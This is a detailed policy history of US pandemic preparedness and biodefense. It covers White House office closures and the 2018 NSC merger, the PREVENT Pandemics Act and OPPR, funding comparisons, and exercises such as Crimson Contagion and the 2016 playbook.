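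GAO also found that the first survey of capabilities had covered federal programmes but had no consistent method for counting what states, hospitals and companies could contribute, even though they own much of what the country needs in an outbreak. HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to write down who makes and enforces joint decisions. In HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds*, Lieberman called the strategy "a good document" but said the government was carrying it out too slowly.

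President Biden's staff updated the National Biodefense Strategy in October 2022 and added pandemic preparedness to its title (White House, *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan*, 2022).

### Did fear of attack bring in more money?

A study group at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put counterterrorism spending in 2017 at $175 billion, nearly fourteen times Watson and Watson's figure of $12.9 billion for health security. Congress gave the Missile Defense Agency roughly $8 billion, less than the health security total.

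These figures measure very different things. The counterterrorism total includes the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and it probably overlaps with the health total because homeland security accounts contain some work on bioterrorism. The health total includes preparation for chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies as well as general hospital and public health programmes. The missile defence figure covers one agency and does not include everything the armed services spend on interceptors. The figures support the claim that counterterrorism received far more than health security, but not the claim that missile defence did.

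Officials at four of the eight agencies told GAO that it was hard to calculate their biodefense spending for the 2018 strategy where they had no specific budget line for it. The coordination team gave the agencies guidance for estimating what percentage of broader programmes counted as biodefense. The total can therefore depend on the percentage assigned to, for example, a hospital grant that pays for both hurricane and epidemic planning.

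Programmes against deliberate attack received more money than those against natural disease in the years just after the anthrax letters, but not as a general rule. Congress gave the influenza programme about $6.1 billion within seven months, more than Project BioShield had for ten years of buying medical countermeasures against attack. Bush's programme against AIDS abroad was larger than either, at $15 billion over five years, though it treated an existing epidemic and did little to prepare Americans for a new one.

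Biodefense and influenza funding differed more in how long they lasted. Congress had set aside ten years of BioShield funding in advance, so companies could expect a buyer for an anthrax vaccine. Influenza preparedness received a large emergency sum and then depended on annual budgets. Fear of attack also helped the influenza programme, since the White House ran it through its homeland security and biological defense staff.

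Supporters of biodefense and of pandemic preparedness still compete for stockpile money. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, complained in *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense* that the Biden administration had planned to move future stockpile money from biodefense to pandemic preparedness. His article is advocacy, but the choice it describes is real, because money spent on smallpox vaccine can't also be spent on masks.

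### The ranking since 2025

The latest security strategy, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), no longer mentions pandemics. It also does not mention infectious disease or biological weapons. It was published that December, less than six years after COVID-19 reached the United States. The strategy criticises earlier ones as lists of wishes and argues that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". It does cover border control, energy, critical minerals and the Golden Dome missile defence system.

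An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless presented preparation for outbreaks as part of the strategy, citing its aim to mitigate "any events that might harm the American people". The phrase comes from a sentence about infrastructure that can withstand disasters and foreign threats. It is broad enough to cover a pandemic or almost anything else, and it gives no agency a reason to spend money on pandemic preparation.

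In February 2026 the journal Nature reported that staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had received emails telling them to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website. According to HealthDay (2026), Nature had seen the emails but could not identify who sent them. Removing the words does not by itself cancel research, but leaders of the National Institutes of Health, the parent agency, had written in January that the institute would concentrate on the infectious diseases Americans currently face, which by definition excludes a future pandemic. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supported research on emerging diseases and work on chemical and radiation threats.

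By August 2026 official interest in biosecurity was returning, largely because officials feared AI could help someone design or make a pathogen. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported that OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies had held several briefings on biological risk. OpenAI was offering the government a version of its GPT model for biodefense, so it had a product to promote. In September two Republican House committee chairs asked three science agencies about gaps in biosecurity, including the risks of combining biotechnology with AI, according to Mondaq's *House Bill Seeks Information On Federal Biotechnology Research And Security* (2026).

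About 30 people at the White House worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, but later, under Trump, there were times when nobody there worked on it full-time. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) defended the decision to move pandemic work into the NSC, beside other biodefense work, but criticised the staff cuts. It urged the administration to hire more staff, put the national security adviser in charge and update the 2022 strategy.

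Fear of attack and an Ebola outbreak both revived the subject. The administration had shut the separate pandemic office, OPPR, but reopened it in the spring of 2026 after the outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

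## Who was responsible for pandemics in the White House, and what changed in 2018?

George W. Bush (in 2001), Barack Obama (in 2009) and Donald Trump (in 2018 and 2025) each closed, merged or emptied the White House office for epidemics. Each time, the White House later opened another one in response to an attack or an outbreak. Only the 2018 decision caused a lasting public dispute, because COVID-19 reached the United States 20 months later.

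| Period | Who handled epidemics at the White House | How the arrangement ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Kenneth Bernard's health security office at the NSC | Bush closed it |
| 2002–2009 | A growing biodefense staff | Obama closed the separate office |
| 2009 to about 2015 | Two NSC teams with other main duties | Obama created a directorate after Ebola |
| About 2015 to May 2018 | Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense | John Bolton merged it with other units |
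| 2018 to January 2021 | Counterproliferation and biodefense directorate | Joe Biden restored a separate directorate |
| January 2021 to July 2025 | The restored directorate, renamed in 2025 | Its last senior director resigned |
| July 2023 to June 2025 | OPPR, alongside the directorate | Its last staff left |
| From July 2026 | One official at OPPR and one at the NSC | OPPR's director received another post that November |

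### From the first office to the Ebola epidemic

Kenneth Bernard, a doctor and career officer in the US Public Health Service, joined President Clinton's NSC staff in 1998. He opened the first White House office for biodefense and health security, according to MDWiki's *Kenneth Bernard (public health officer)*. He had investigated epidemics for the CDC and served as a health attaché in Geneva, but Government Executive's *Kenneth W. Bernard* (2004) reported that at the White House he relied most on his knowledge of bureaucracy. NSC officials cannot give orders to departments, so Bernard's method was to get the departments to see a policy as their own before they had to carry it out.

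The Bush administration closed the office in 2001, and the anthrax letters followed that autumn. Bernard was back in the White House by November 2002, working on biodefense until January 2005, according to the Defense Science Board's *Kenneth Bernard*. Some of the staff belonged to the Homeland Security Council, a second White House body that Bush had set up for domestic security. Richard Hatchett, the council's director for biodefense policy in 2005 and 2006, was a principal author of the influenza plan with 324 actions, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security.

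In 2009 Obama combined the staffs of the two councils, and the separate health security office closed. Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert* reports that responsibility for epidemics went to two teams, one for resilience (recovery from disasters of every kind) and one for weapons of mass destruction. Obama's officials later criticised Trump for a very similar arrangement.

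In PBS's *Why U.S. national security community has never prioritized public health until now*, Bernard said the cause was cultural, because diplomats and defence officials had seen health mainly as a matter of looking after their own people. Nobody would abolish the NSC's Russia office because a new boss found Russia uninteresting, he said, but new bosses did that to the health office. Bernard is not a neutral witness, since one of the offices was his. But the closures of 2001 and 2009 both came in a new president's first year, which fits his account.

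The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed problems with splitting the work among several NSC teams. Each team dealt with its own set of agencies, and none could see the whole response, according to *Lessons Ignored*, a 2020 Just Security article attacking the later merger. Federal policy on screening travellers had gaps, and several governors reacted by forcing medical staff returning from Africa into quarantine.

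Obama put Ron Klain, a Democratic political adviser, in charge of the response. Under the policy that followed, all travellers from the affected countries had to enter through five airports. Officials screened them on arrival, and local health departments monitored them for 21 days. This required the aviation regulator to bring in the airlines and the Department of Homeland Security to trace where each journey had begun. Customs officers then had to pick out the travellers, the CDC had to plan the health checks, and the states had to agree to all of it. The health secretary has no authority over customs officers or governors, so only the White House could bring them together.

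Accounts differ on when Obama made this arrangement a permanent Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014. Klain wrote in 2019 that Obama created it after Ebola had been beaten in West Africa in 2015 and after Klain had left his job. Neither account cites a founding order, which would settle the date. 2015 is more credible because Klain had urged Obama to create the office and knew when he left his own job. Beth Cameron designed the directorate and became its first senior director.

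### What happened in the spring of 2018

Trump kept the directorate during his first year. Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, who had run the US programme against malaria under Bush and Obama, took charge of it in 2017. He reported to both the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, and the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert.

Andrea Hall, who had the office next to his, was senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefense, so the NSC already had two senior directors with biodefense in their titles. Both testified to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense in November 2017.

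In March 2018 Trump chose John Bolton to replace McMaster. Bolton started work in April, and Bossert left the next day. Bossert had called for a comprehensive strategy against pandemics and biological attacks, so pandemic preparedness lost a supporter who saw the president regularly. Ziemer's last day was 8 May, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak. The Independent's *Top White House official in charge of pandemic response exits* (2018) reported that the White House would not replace him and had broken up his team.

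Two of Ziemer's staff joined the unit for weapons of mass destruction. Another official's post moved to the unit for international organisations. Hall took over the work on the biodefense strategy and, according to Government Executive, supervised the remaining specialists. One of them was Luciana Borio, an infectious disease doctor who had led responses to epidemics at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

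Tim Morrison took over the combined directorate in July. It covered biodefense and counterproliferation, which means stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*, published in March 2020, Morrison listed the directorate's three parts as arms control and nonproliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefense.

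The White House said the change was meant to reduce bureaucracy. Its spokesman said Ziemer had left "on the warmest terms", but a person familiar with the reorganisation told reporters that Ziemer had tried and failed to save his team. Another administration official said anonymously, "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains." That is a fair description of the immediate effect. The specialists stayed and their subject was still covered, but the White House lost the only senior director who worked solely on it and had his own access to the president's top advisers.

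The same week, the administration asked Congress to cancel $252 million left over from the West African Ebola epidemic. At a symposium for the centenary of the 1918 influenza, Borio called pandemic influenza the leading threat to health security and said she feared the country was not ready.

### The argument that coordination suffered

The critics made specific predictions in May 2018, well before COVID-19. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought highly of Hall but expected her to have too little time, because her team would now have to deal with epidemics along with North Korea and Iran. Klain predicted that epidemic work would always come second to weapons, and that the staff would focus on deliberate attacks and neglect natural outbreaks, which are more frequent.

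Jeremy Konyndyk, who had led foreign disaster assistance under Obama, was worried because the administration was shrinking the funds for stopping outbreaks abroad while removing the official most likely to defend them at the White House. He called this a rollback of lessons the country had learned over 15 years. Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, wrote to Trump that the decision could lead to American deaths.

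Just Security argued that the remaining specialists were capable but now had little influence and few ways to reach decision-makers. To get a meeting on an outbreak, they first had to persuade a senior director whose other responsibilities included nuclear weapons.

In November 2019, a bipartisan group of legislators and experts convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that the White House restore the directorate and name a senior leader for biological crises. On 18 February 2020, 27 senators asked Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, to appoint a global health security expert, according to PolitiFact's *Biden restores White House office for global health security*. The November recommendation deserves more weight than most of what people said in 2020 because it came before the pandemic and so could not have been an attempt to assign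 blame for it.

Cameron published the best-known criticism in the Washington Post in March 2020. She acknowledged that biological experts still worked in the White House but wrote that there had been "no clear White House-led structure" to oversee the response to the new coronavirus, and that this had cost valuable time. She had built the directorate, so she was not an impartial judge of its worth, but she also knew its daily work better than most people.

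### The argument that the merger removed overlap

Bolton replied that streamlining the NSC had not weakened biodefense. He said global health had remained a top priority and credited the NSC's experts with an effective response to Ebola in Africa in 2018 and 2019. Morrison, who had run the combined directorate for a year, defended the merger at greater length.

Morrison thought the NSC staff had grown too large, as did some people in the other party. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that it had quadrupled since the Clinton years, to nearly 400 people. Morrison also argued that officials working on biological weapons and those working on epidemics need much of the same knowledge, and that putting them together made both stronger. Hall and Ziemer had neighbouring offices and similar titles, which gives some support to his claim of overlap.

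He also wrote that the directorate's staff had drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of September 2018 and the presidential memorandum for carrying it out. They had prepared an executive order on modernising influenza vaccines and coordinated US help against Ebola in Congo. He said later cuts to the NSC had spared the biodefense staff, but he worried that further cuts could do harm.

Morrison told the conservative Daily Signal that nobody had lost a position and that the merger had removed layers from the reporting chain. The article, *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* (Lucas, 2020), also quotes James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who thought the dispute was exaggerated. He said that the health department leads in a pandemic and the NSC has only a minor, coordinating role.

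Carafano's argument is hard to reconcile with Morrison's. Morrison wrote that only the NSC has staff who make sure the president sees all the options and check that the agencies carry out the decision. If he is right, it matters how much time those staff have for an outbreak. The Ebola screening also counts against Carafano's argument, because coordination was what the government had lacked.

Bolton's Ebola example is weak evidence that the merged team could coordinate customs, hospitals and governors at home. Just Security pointed out that the Congo outbreak never seriously threatened the United States, and that many health experts criticised the American response anyway. Even a successful response would have shown mainly that the team could support efforts abroad.

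### Which claims can documents settle?

The White House dissolved the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, which had its own senior director, in May 2018. President Biden created one again in 2021. Morrison was therefore wrong to deny the dissolution, although he was right that much of the work continued. The Washington Post's fact-checkers found neither account "entirely incorrect" and declined to rule.

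The claim that nobody lost a position could be checked against staff lists. It is true only of the people who worked under Ziemer, since his post ended when he left.

The claim about layers is doubtful, given what is already public. A specialist in Ziemer's team reported to Ziemer, who reported to McMaster and Bossert. After July 2018 the same specialist reported to Morrison, who presumably reported to Bolton, so the specialist was still two steps from the national security adviser. But Morrison had more subjects to cover as senior director than Ziemer had.

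Some of the critics' claims are also wrong. Ziemer stayed for a month after Bolton took over, although Klain wrote that Bolton dismantled the unit that day. Morrison had handed his directorate to a successor who still held the post in March 2020, although Klain said that year that nobody on the NSC staff was in charge when the coronavirus arrived. Cameron's complaint that the structure was unclear is more careful and harder to refute.

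The biodefense strategy is the best documented example of the merged directorate's performance, and it supports both sides a little. Congress had been waiting for the strategy for more than a year when Ziemer left, and the White House published it four months later. But Ziemer had overseen much of the drafting, so only part of the credit belongs to the new directorate. The missed January 2019 deadline and the NSC staff turnover that agencies complained about to GAO both came after the merger. Nothing shows that the merger caused either, but they weaken the claim that the combined directorate was stronger.

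### Did the merger slow the response in 2020?

To show that the merger slowed the response, a historian would need a dated record of when the NSC's biodefense specialists first heard of the outbreak in Wuhan, when they told their senior director, and when the senior director asked for a meeting of the departments. A long delay before the specialists told the senior director would count against the merger, as would a meeting request that was held up by one on weapons.

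Inglesby's prediction about competing subjects could be checked against records from January 2020. On 5 January, two days after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limits on its uranium enrichment. A directorate for counterproliferation would have had to deal with that. Calendars and emails from the following two weeks could show whether this delayed work on the virus.

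The same papers might show that the merger was not to blame. If the specialists' advice reached O'Brien or the president promptly but was not acted on, advice from a separate directorate would probably have had no more effect. Ziemer's team also answered to the president, and a senior director with more time could not have forced him to listen.

The public may be able to obtain some of these papers. Federal law opened the records of Trump's first term to public requests in January 2026, five years after it ended, though classified papers can stay closed for much longer. Even a complete record would not show whether the response in January 2020 would have been different with Ziemer's directorate in place. A comparison with earlier outbreaks would help, but no administration has faced similar outbreaks both with and without such a directorate.

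The merger probably made a slow start more likely, though nobody has measured by how much. It cannot explain most of the mask shortage, because NSC directorates have never bought masks. A full-time senior director might have pressed the health department about the stockpile between 2018 and 2020, but Congress would still have had to provide the money, and manufacturers would have needed time.

### Biden's order and the law of 2022

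On his first day in office, 20 January 2021, Biden restored the directorate under its old name by executive order, PolitiFact reported. The order required a senior director to lead the directorate and oversee an interagency council on global health security that dated from 2016. Biden's successor could reverse the order without Congress, just as Biden had issued it.

Legislators from both parties wanted a firmer arrangement, and in December 2022 they passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which required an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The president would appoint its director, and it could have up to 25 staff, according to STAT News' *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023), which suggested that the era of temporary White House "czars" for each new disease might be over. The law also called for a report to Congress every two years and a five-year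 outlook, according to *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)* in Malone News, a right-leaning newsletter that defended the office as consistent with conservative ideas of government.

The White House opened OPPR on 21 July 2023, half a year after the law (KFF Health News, *White House Opens Permanent Pandemic Preparedness Office*). Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, became its first director on 7 August. The office took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox (American Hospital Association, *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*, 2023).

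The NSC directorate remained, and HSToday listed Friedrichs as both its senior director and the head of OPPR. Having one person lead both offices avoided disputes between them but also suggests that their work overlapped. People often confuse the two, as TIME did when it described OPPR as Biden's restored office under a new name. The distinction became important in 2025 because OPPR had been created by statute and the directorate only by executive order.

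Nikki Romanik, OPPR's deputy director under Biden, described its record in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, published in August 2025. The office led the domestic response to bird flu, a more dangerous strain of mpox, and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. It surveyed federal investment in medicines, vaccines and tests to find out what the country lacked. It also formed an alliance with other countries and drug companies to protect supplies of critical medicines. Romanik helped run the office, and her list contains more activities than measured results.

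### How the office emptied

The second Trump administration inherited six OPPR staff in January 2025. By the end of June all six had left, and Trump had not appointed a director. Romanik's article in Think Global Health reports that the office once had more than 20 staff, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, published in July 2026, reports a peak of 15. The two may have counted officials on loan from other agencies differently, but by either count most of the staff had left before Trump took office.

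Reports also disagree about which post Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and biosecurity expert, held. Several news organisations wrote in February 2025 that Trump had appointed him to lead OPPR, and NOTUS repeated it in 2026. According to Romanik, that appointment never took effect. Parker instead became the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, with a small team left over from the Biden years. Romanik is the better source here, because she gives his actual title and knew both offices from the inside. Parker resigned in July 2025, and the White House then had no senior official for pandemics.

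The vacancy delayed at least one policy. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order restricting gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful to people. He gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to issue new guidelines for researchers. More than a year later it still had not issued them. A former official told NOTUS that the people handling the subject kept leaving. Trump wanted this policy, so it is hard to blame the delay on his indifference.

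In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the administration again appointed staff to work on pandemic preparedness. It put Sara Brenner, a doctor on loan from the health department, in charge of OPPR, where she was the only official. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. The White House told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. Former officials praised both women but doubted that two people could do the work, and one said that nobody could run OPPR alone.

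It was also unclear which plan they were using. OPPR's former staff had written a successor to the 2016 playbook for biological incidents and had passed it to the NSC when the office emptied. One former official believed the administration had consulted it but did not know whether anyone was following it. On 16 July, American Oversight (2026), a group that uses public records requests to investigate the government, asked OPPR and the health department for their current plans and for records of meetings and Brenner's appointment.

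Despite the lack of a White House pandemic office, US funding for Ebola arrived at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026). The effects of the new leadership structure were unknown. They will be hard to isolate because the administration had also abolished USAID, the foreign aid agency that had handled much of the response to earlier outbreaks.

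KFF listed Brenner as OPPR's director on 10 November 2026, but on 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named her acting commissioner of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down* gave her predecessor's departure date as 4 December. *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that follows infectious disease, described her career without mentioning OPPR or a successor there. If she has left OPPR and nobody has replaced her, the office is empty again.

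### Did the law make the office more durable?

OPPR had staff for just under two years before it emptied, less than any of the separate offices that presidents had created on their own authority. That comparison is a little unfair, because Biden opened it late in his term. What matters more is how long each office lasted under the next president:

- Bernard's office and Bush's biodefense office both closed within the new president's first year.
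- Obama's directorate lasted almost 16 months under Trump.
- Biden's restored directorate kept a senior director for about six months of Trump's second term.
- OPPR kept staff for about five months and never had a director in that time.

The statute made no visible difference to whether the office survived. Five cases cannot prove much, particularly as the last two involve the same president in the same year, but the law failed to protect the office in its first test under an unsympathetic White House.

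The law may have made it easier to bring the office back, because in July 2026 the administration could put an official into a post that already existed. OPPR was without staff for about a year, compared with gaps of some six years after 2009 and more than two and a half years after 2018. But Bush also rebuilt a biodefense staff fairly quickly after the anthrax letters, without a statute, and the Ebola outbreak is at least as likely to explain the timing in 2026.

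Romanik considers the administration in breach of its legal duty to maintain the office. Congress can hold hearings on that alleged breach, but it could hardly do the same for an NSC directorate, which a president is free to close. The law caps the office's staff at 25 but sets no minimum, and it lets the president decide when to name a director. A stronger law might set a minimum staff size and a deadline for naming a director, or withhold money from another part of the White House until the office has one. Presidents of either party would probably resist such terms, since they guard their control over their own staff.

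## What had exercises and audits shown before 2020?

Officials and outside experts kept rehearsing for an epidemic while presidents opened and closed the White House offices for epidemics. Most of the rehearsals were tabletop exercises, in which players sit in a meeting room, hear news of an invented emergency from a facilitator, and discuss what they would do. In a functional exercise, players handle the simulated emergency from their own offices or emergency centres over real communication links, but nobody deploys to the field, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' engineering pamphlet *EP 1110-2-13*.

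A tabletop exercise is cheap to run and can show within an hour that two departments read the same plan differently. But a player who says her department would ship ventilators does not have to arrange the paperwork, transport or funding. In a functional exercise, staff have to try to arrange these things, so they discover which requests go unanswered. After either kind of exercise, organisers write an after-action report, which FEMA expects to cover strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions.

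### Five rehearsals

| Exercise | Date | Organisers | Imagined disease | Deaths in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | 22–23 June 2001 | Johns Hopkins University and three other institutes | Smallpox, released by terrorists | About 1,000 in the first two weeks |
| Transition exercise | 13 January 2017 | Obama's White House | A new influenza | No published total |
| Clade X | 15 May 2018 | Johns Hopkins | An engineered virus, released by extremists | 150 million worldwide in 20 months |
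| Crimson Contagion | January to August 2019 | HHS | H7N9 bird flu from China | 586,000 in the United States |
| Event 201 | 18 October 2019 | Johns Hopkins, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation | A coronavirus caught from pigs | 65 million worldwide in 18 months |

In the Dark Winter exercise, former senator Sam Nunn played the president and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The country had 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine, too few to contain the outbreak, and the players argued over whether Washington or the governors controlled vaccination and travel. The government later bought enough vaccine for every American, but the anthrax letters arrived three months after the exercise, so it is hard to say how much the exercise influenced the purchase. Nobody had settled who controlled travel by March 2020, when Rhode Island police stopped cars with New York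 plates to tell the occupants to quarantine.

The January 2017 exercise brought Trump's incoming team together with the Obama officials they were about to replace. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, included a pandemic because she thought emerging disease was among the gravest risks the new administration would face, according to FactCheck.org's *Contrary to Trump’s Claim, A Pandemic Was Widely Expected at Some Point*. In the scenario, some countries imposed travel bans, as many did in 2020. A tabletop exercise mainly teaches the people who take part, and Politico reported that by March 2020 about two-thirds of the Trump appointees who attended had left the administration.

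The Clade X exercise took place a week after Ziemer left the White House. Current and former officials, including former Senate leader Tom Daschle, played the president's advisers in simulated NSC meetings. The simulated pandemic went 20 months without a vaccine, and the organisers concluded that the country needed to be able to develop one for a new pathogen in months. Development was much faster in the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators authorised a vaccine eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genome.

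The players in Event 201 came from business, government and public health. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) quotes the organisers' finding that a severe pandemic could cause "major cascading economic and societal consequences" as well as illness and death. The finding was correct, but no government could have acted on it in the ten weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan. The exercise's fictional coronavirus killed several times as many people as COVID-19 did. In January 2020 the organisers had to explain publicly that they had not made a prediction.

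### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion was the largest of the five and the only one with a functional exercise. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, ran it as a series. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019), which hosted it, list two tabletops in January and April 2019, a seminar in May and the functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. The functional exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, the NSC, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

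In the scenario, tourists fall ill in China and fly home, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The functional exercise began 47 days after that case, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. COVID-19 reached that American death toll in about May 2021 and eventually passed a million, so the scale of the planners' scenario was roughly right.

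#### Who led

Federal plans from 2017 and 2018 put HHS in charge of a pandemic, with FEMA coordinating support. Deputies from the departments had agreed to this in an earlier 90-minute tabletop. But before the August exercise, some officials thought HHS would lead the whole response, while others thought it would lead only on health and FEMA would handle the rest. Participants acted on the second view and did not know whom to report to. HHS and FEMA each sent the NSC its own briefing for senior leaders, and the recipients could not tell which was official.

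The confusion had a legal basis in two presidential directives. The first, from 2003, gives the homeland security secretary the lead in domestic incidents. The second, from 2016, lets a different department lead in unusual cases but gives it no means of assigning work to other departments or paying for it. FEMA has those means in a hurricane. HHS asked the White House to reconcile the directives. In March 2020, seven months after the exercise, the White House moved the lead for the pandemic response from HHS to FEMA.

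#### Who paid

Participants put the cost of manufacturing vaccine alone at $6.2 billion, and HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as the virus was identified. Congress had rarely put money into the department's emergency fund, and a special appropriation could take more than two months. FEMA's disaster fund was larger, but the legal definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics. Presidents had used emergency declarations against a disease only twice, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey in 2000, and HHS thought a nationwide declaration was unlikely.

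Money came more easily in 2020 than participants in the exercise had feared. Trump declared a nationwide emergency on 13 March and had approved major disaster declarations for all fifty states by mid-April. Congress provided $8.3 billion eleven days after the White House asked for money. The danger identified in the exercise was a slow appropriation, but more of the delay in 2020 came before the request, which the White House did not make until 24 February, five weeks after the first American case.

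#### Who supplied equipment

The United States could not make enough N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter airborne particles), needles or syringes for a severe pandemic. HHS expected other countries to keep their stocks for their own citizens. Federal participants did not know whether they could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and ended the exercise without an answer. Trump invoked the Act on 18 March 2020 and used it nine days later to order General Motors to make ventilators, when hospitals were already short.

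States had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they wrote what HHS called essay-style requests. Federal offices often did not acknowledge these, so the states sent them again, adding to the backlog. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators from the national stockpile. HHS made its own estimate of the state's needs and refused. This surprised state officials, who had believed the ventilators were already theirs.

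Much the same argument took place in public in March 2020. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York asked for 30,000 ventilators and received about 4,000, and the president said on television that he doubted the state needed so many. New York's epidemic peaked well below the forecasts, so the federal government had some reason to be cautious. But the state and federal governments had no agreed way to decide who was right, although the exercise had shown that they needed one.

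Participants also underestimated how long restrictions would last. In the exercise, the CDC advised schools to delay opening for six weeks, and Chicago estimated that this would cost the city $40 million a week. States were reluctant to follow the advice without a promise of federal money. Almost every American school closed in March 2020, and most did not reopen their classrooms that school year.

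HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, two months before the first reports from Wuhan. Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, signed the covering letter to the final version on 9 December. That left too little time to build a mask factory, but the White House could have quickly decided which department was in charge.

### The 2016 playbook

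After the Ebola epidemic, NSC staff wrote the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*, a guide for officials coordinating the response to the next new disease. Finished in 2016, it consists mostly of questions to ask at each stage of an outbreak, and lists which agencies should answer them and what officials must then decide. For many decisions, it names the level of NSC committee responsible, up to the president.

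One human case of a pathogen with pandemic potential, anywhere in the world, counts as an "elevated threat" to the United States, and several confirmed cases make the threat "credible". Novel coronaviruses are on the list of pathogens of concern. China had reported 41 confirmed cases of the new virus by 12 January 2020, so the threat was "credible" by these criteria more than a week before the first American case.

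At that stage, officials were supposed to ask HHS whether laboratories were keeping up with testing and returning results on time. They were also supposed to find funding and consider restricting travel, declaring a public health emergency and increasing production of medical supplies. An appendix includes the question of whether health workers have enough protective equipment. If they do, officials should decide what would signal that supplies are running out, and if not, they should consider whether the national stockpile should release some to the states.

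Politico published the playbook in March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials replied that it was dated and that newer plans had replaced it. In May, Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell said that Obama had left no plan, then admitted he had been wrong. Kayleigh McEnany, the White House press secretary, said the administration had replaced the playbook with a better plan from 2018 and with the Crimson Contagion report.

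McEnany's answer does not hold up well. The playbook was meant to complement an earlier version of the pandemic plan she cited, because the plan covers operations and the playbook covers decisions at the White House. Participants in Crimson Contagion had tested the 2018 version of the plan, and the HHS report on the exercise, which McEnany also offered as a replacement for the playbook, found that the plan did not explain how the government would organise itself under HHS leadership.

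The critics have not shown that using the playbook would have changed much. It was explicitly not a comprehensive plan, and the administration took some of the steps it listed, including restricting travel and declaring a public health emergency on 31 January, whether or not anyone had consulted it. The playbook's question about testing might have mattered most, if someone had kept asking it through February.

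### Masks, ventilators and staff

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 respirators. In early 2020 it had about 12 million usable ones. HHS estimated that the country would need up to 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic.

The stockpile's managers knew the masks were missing. They had an annual budget of around $600 million, which Congress limited further during the deficit disputes after 2011, and they prioritized drugs and vaccines that no commercial market would supply. A New York Times investigation in 2021 found that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the budget for most of the decade. The managers' reasoning made sense in an ordinary year, when anyone could buy masks from a hospital supplier and only the government bought anthrax vaccine, but it failed when every country wanted masks at once. The agencies that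 advised on purchases had said in HHS's *2017-2018 PHEMCE SIP* (2017) that all their plans depended on available appropriations.

In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the department had bought pandemic supplies for its own staff without first working out what it needed. About 200,000 respirators at its airport security agency were past the manufacturer's guarantee. GAO concluded in 2022 that the national stockpile had contained most of the recommended types of medical supplies in recent years, but often not in the recommended quantities. When the HHS inspector general surveyed 323 hospitals in late March 2020, many reported severe shortages of tests and protective equipment. One had received 1,000 masks from government supplies, half of them for children.

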